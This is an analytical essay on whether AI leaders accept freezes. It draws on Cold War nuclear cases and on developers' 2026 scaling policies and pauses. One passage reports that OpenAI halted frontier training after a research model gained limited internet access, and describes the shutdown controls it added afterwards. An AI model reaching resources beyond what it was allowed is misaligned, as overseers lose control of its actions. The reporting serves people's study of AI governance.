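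*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead limits how many computing operations developers may use for training. Its drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly but chose operations because they are easier to define and measure. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs that use at least 10²² operations, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips can perform in about a week.

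The draft is therefore closer to an equal cap on new training than to a cap on capability. A developer with better methods gets a stronger model from the same number of operations. People could also keep using existing models, because the drafters accept that nobody can stop the use of published weights. Existing leads would survive at first, as they would under a freeze.

As methods improved, though, a fixed allowance of operations would produce more capability each year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise points out that controls on computing power alone let progress in data and algorithms continue. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on better algorithms too. Checking that restriction is harder than counting chips, because a small team can work on an algorithm without building anything that inspectors could see.

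The draft also bans post-training existing models with more than 10²³ operations. This matters for followers such as Z.ai, which relied on post-training for GLM-5.3. At the chip speed the draft gives, 16 chips would reach the limit in about ten weeks, while a hidden cluster of 750 would reach it in a day and a half. One such run might add little, but if inspectors took four months to find the cluster, it could complete about 80.

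## What leaders have done with short-lived advantages

A leader that expects rivals to catch up should want a freeze, provided it holds, and the follower should want to delay it. The early nuclear arms race allows a rough test of this. Three times between 1945 and 1972, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in a new weapon, or about to be, and American officials argued over whether to accept a limit. Historians can now read much of what those officials told each other in private.

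### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one for about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. American officials had disagreed widely about how long this monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science advisers, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, thought the Soviets would need one to two decades (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

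Secrecy also kept most officials, including those deciding what to do with the atomic monopoly, from knowing how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a limit far stricter than a freeze. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages, but would keep producing until the authority existed. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's version, presented on 14 June, added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and made a survey of Soviet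 resources the first step.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs while it learned what uranium the Soviets had, and could then back out. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's plan would have had the Americans disarm before they could know whether anyone else was complying. The United Nations commission backed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed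 because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council.

Some of this fits the theory. In November 1945 Bush, who expected a short monopoly, drafted a staged plan whose last step was for the United States to convert its bombs to peaceful use. Groves, who expected a long one, opposed international control. But their preferences may have shaped their estimates, since someone who wants to keep a monopoly has a motive to believe it will last. Soviet behaviour also fits what the theory predicts for a follower. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Soviet documents to suggest that he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Criticising Baruch's plan while offering a reasoned alternative served that purpose, whether or not he thought an agreement was possible.

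But there are several other good explanations for the outcome, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed under almost any handling. Stalin would probably have seen a threat to his state's survival in any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington. The United States was also sending its soldiers home and, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes, wanted the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. Domestic politics mattered too. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal.

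The United States found it hard to turn its atomic monopoly into anything lasting. Secretary of State James Byrnes used the bomb as leverage in meetings with the Soviets, then turned to cooperation when he found that it wasn't winning concessions. The United States also didn't attack while it alone had the bomb, an extreme step that the commitment problem can make tempting. It had so few bombs that it had little prospect of a quick victory.

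In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project before anyone had a working bomb. Neither side would have had a finished weapon to give up, so the quarrel over who should disarm first would have been easier to avoid. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing a crime.

### The test that Bush wanted to postpone

The United States scheduled a hydrogen bomb test for 1 November 1952. Hydrogen bombs can be hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The test device weighed about 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon, and usable bombs were roughly another 18 months away.

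According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, urged Acheson, by then secretary of state, to delay the test. Bush and Oppenheimer both sat on a State Department panel on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Allen Dulles of the CIA as another member. In a private meeting on 6 May, the panel chose Oppenheimer as chairman and decided to broaden its terms of reference.

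Bush had in mind an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a weapon. It would have needed no inspectors, because other countries can detect such a large explosion from far away. Bush also objected to the test's date, three days before a presidential election, because the next president would have no say in whether to hold it.

Nobody seems to have had a firm estimate of how long an American lead would last. The argument was more about the consequences of losing the race. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the government's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the bomb in 1949 because they thought American nuclear technology was strong enough for the country to risk restraint even if the Soviets showed none. A memorandum in State Department records takes the opposite view, that about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs would have the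 greatest possible military significance and that a Soviet lead in them would be disastrous.

The test went ahead on schedule. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The lead therefore lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as catching up, as with Kimi K3.

A short postponement of the test would probably have done the Americans little harm. If they had waited six months for a Soviet answer and then tested, they would still have tested two and a half years before the Soviets tested a full hydrogen bomb. Delaying the research would have been riskier. If they had begun their programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953, and taken as long as they actually did, they would have tested in April 1956, five months after the Soviets.

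The Soviets might not have agreed to a test ban. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no sign that Stalin or his scientists ever hesitated over building the weapon, which they knew might be possible from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from American public statements. *In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's history of the decision, opens with a similar quotation: if the bomb is possible, people can delay it but not prevent it. This is a serious objection to the postponement, but not a decisive one. Nobody offered Stalin a ban, and a government determined to build a weapon can still accept one if its rival is about to pull ahead.

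The test may also have shortened the lead it created. The Bulletin's article argues that fallout from the explosion could have shown Soviet scientists the essential secret, that the fuel had burned under strong compression. The evidence is indirect. The Americans gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and the British learned the key to the design from it. If Soviet scientists did the same with fallout from the 1952 test, the Americans lost some of their lead by testing the device, much as an AI developer loses some of its lead when rivals train on its model's answers.

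Domestic politics also discouraged restraint. Two years later, Oppenheimer's accusers cited his advice to delay the test when they challenged his security clearance.

### Missiles with several warheads

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968, and the Soviet Union began its tests in the summer of 1973. Kieninger (2016) recounts this history from American archives in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

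By then the Americans had seen a follower reject a freeze. President Johnson proposed one in 1964, and the Soviets refused because it would have locked in American superiority. Johnson tried again in person in 1967, but the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, kept changing the subject. The United States had 1,054 launchers for long-range missiles, while American officials expected the Soviets to have at most 550 by mid-1968. Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before they negotiated, and they had nearly done so by 1969, which made that year a better time for a deal.

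The two sides could verify a MIRV ban from a distance only if they agreed to it before flight testing was finished. Each could detect the other's tests with satellites and radar, but once a country had completed its tests, the only way to know what it had deployed was to send inspectors to count the warheads on its missiles. The Americans had made seven flight tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

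That month Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed that both sides "stop where we are". They would freeze the number of launchers and ban MIRVs and anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Smith had support in Congress, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for an immediate suspension of new deployments. But President Nixon forbade him to put the idea to the Soviets, and in 1971 Nixon told his military chiefs, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves".

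Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger believed they had time. Smith's agency predicted that the Soviets could have up to eight warheads on each of their largest missiles by 1978. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the new five-year agreement, SALT I, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. SALT I capped the number of missile launchers, with a higher cap for the Soviet Union, but did not limit MIRVs.

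The Soviets deployed their first MIRVs in 1974, and Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger had misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. The American lead had lasted five years in testing and two to four years in deployment, depending on when the first American MIRVs entered service. Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972, while most histories of the Minuteman III missile give 1970.

Kissinger's narrow forecast about warhead numbers was defensible. An official estimate from June 1972 put the American total at about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet total at 3,700. The Soviets then added about 500 a year to their land-based force. At that rate, they would have needed more than four years to close the gap of 2,200, even if the Americans had added none.

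But the total was the wrong measure, because MIRVs gave an advantage to whoever fired first. If 400 large Soviet missiles carried eight accurate warheads each, the Soviets could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos, about three per silo. According to a Defense Department history, a couple of hundred such missiles could have destroyed the most accurate American ones in a surprise attack. The Americans were therefore less safe once both sides had MIRVs than when neither did.

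By March 1973 Kissinger was warning privately of an "unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs had no limit. In May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the Americans kept the ones they had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger later admitted that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him. In March 1974 he tried for unequal limits in America's favour and failed again. That November the two sides provisionally agreed on an equal ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, so the Americans had given up their claim to a lead.

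This case supports the theory best. The leader refused a freeze while it expected to stay ahead, then asked for one when its lead was ending. By then, the follower had no reason to accept.

There were other motives too. Nixon had little interest in arms control and wanted to tie it to Soviet help in Vietnam. He and Kissinger also missed the nuclear superiority America had in the early 1960s, which Nixon thought had settled the Cuban missile crisis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said they could not trust a ban without on-site inspections. This objection looks weak, because the State Department, the arms control agency and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all thought American intelligence could monitor a ban from outside.

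Kieninger argues that the White House used verification as a pretext. Under pressure from Congress, it proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970 but added inspections that it knew the Soviets would reject. Each side's terms also favored its own program. The United States, which had almost finished its tests, proposed banning testing and deployment but allowing production. The Soviets, who had not begun testing, replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests.

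That reply is also a reason to doubt that Smith's plan would have worked. The Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs in the first talks in 1969 either, and Kieninger, who had only American records, says we do not know whether Moscow would have accepted it.

The same negotiations did produce a lasting limit on ABMs. The Soviets had a system around Moscow, the Americans were building one to protect missile silos, and the 1972 treaty let each side have two sites. Both wanted to avoid an expensive race to build defences, and neither had to give up a lead it thought it could keep. The treaty also weakened the main justification for MIRVs, which was to overwhelm a large Soviet defence.

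### What the cases can and cannot show

| | Atomic bomb | Hydrogen bomb | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead began | July 1945 | November 1952 | August 1968 |
| Expected length | Four years (Bush and Conant) to two decades (Groves) | No firm estimate | At least to 1977, in total warheads (Kissinger) |
| Actual length | Four years | Nine months to three years | Five years in testing, two to four in deployment |
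| Limit under discussion | International ownership of atomic materials | A delay, then a ban on tests | A ban on tests and deployment |
| American choice | Offered control in stages, keeping its bombs until late in the process | Tested on schedule | Completed its tests and left MIRVs out of SALT I |

The expected length of the lead doesn't predict these choices on its own. Nixon and Kissinger refused a limit because they thought they had plenty of time, while supporters of the test in 1952 feared they had too little. Leaders can reject a limit whether they feel secure or threatened, and either belief can be wrong.

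Three cases are too few to show how often leaders accept limits. These three are famous partly because the limits failed, and a list that began with the ABM treaty would look more hopeful. They also all involve the same two countries during the Cold War, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of a short lead from that of deep mistrust. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, and note that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

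The comparison with AI has further weaknesses. States controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies build most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that additional nuclear weapons add little value once a country can strike back after any attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau like this. A country that was behind in nuclear weapons could therefore catch up in the way that mattered by building enough of them, but a follower in AI may never reach that point.

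Nuclear leads also lasted years. The talks that led to SALT I took 30 months, half as long as the American lead in MIRV testing. Talks of that length would last several times longer than any AI lag measured in 2026.

### What developers promise about their rivals

AI developers already have rules for when a rival is close behind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need before release. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

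OpenAI attached four conditions to the announcement, which *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes in full. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

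A rival could meet the clause's main condition quite often. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, and people who download the weights can usually undo the safeguards. Each time an open-weight model reached a level OpenAI considers high-risk, OpenAI could argue that the clause applied. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival would then be easy to keep. The requirement to announce any adjustment matters more, because outsiders can check it.

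Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether this was a promise to pause unilaterally.

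Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because, if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

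The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains two promises to delay, and both depend on rivals. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
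- If every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Restraint would be hardest when one close rival has weak safeguards, and neither promise covers that situation. Outside the cases the promises cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. This is close to the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead in hacking for five months at most, so a promise that applies only when there is clear evidence that no rival is close may seldom apply for long.

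The first promise may already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably had not met the threshold. Whether the promise now binds depends on how close Anthropic thinks its competitors are. With OpenAI ranked just behind it, Anthropic could reasonably say that it has no significant lead.

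### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI also paused some of its work twice in 2026 without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, and said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

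These pauses barely weakened OpenAI's position. The two together lasted about 25 days, and the first covered only part of the company's training. The frontier has recently advanced by roughly one ECI point a month, so OpenAI lost a point at most. That is small compared with the 8-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones, though it might decide which American company is first for a few weeks. Both pauses had an end date or a specific problem to fix, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a long one.

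On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes principles for AI legislation. Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build and test it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

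A company that stops selling new models can keep training them and using them for its own research, and its rivals can no longer copy their answers. The pause costs Anthropic revenue, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it leaves the company's research lead intact and perhaps larger, although outsiders could not measure it. In 1952, postponing the test was likewise a much smaller concession than stopping the research would have been.

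Employees had been arguing about this before the announcement. Axios reported in November that many staff at both companies thought their strongest models were unsafe to release. Some believed the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

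So far the two companies have acted more cautiously than their written promises required. Neither had promised to stop in these circumstances regardless of what its rivals did, yet both stopped something. But they did so while they had the top two public models, when restraint is easiest. A better test would be whether a company that has fallen behind still holds back a model it thinks is unsafe.

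### What governments say

The American and Chinese governments have stated aims that fit their positions. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan subtitled *Winning the Race*, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against the technology becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

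The United States wanted to keep its lead, and China wanted wider access to the technology, which would help it catch up. Neither government was offering a freeze. Later actions on both sides fit these aims. The United States tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, while Chinese developers went on publishing the weights of their best models. The Soviets called for disarmament in 1946 while they were building an atomic bomb, so a follower's appeal for cooperation is weak evidence of what it would accept once it had caught up.

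### Simulated races

Simulations let people play through choices that real governments have not yet faced. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which players take the parts of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

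These results come from the facilitators' experience running the sessions. They are useful for finding problems that negotiators might overlook, such as the theft of a leading model during talks. To learn how a short lead affects the willingness to sign, researchers would have to run many games that differ only in how long the leader expects to stay ahead.
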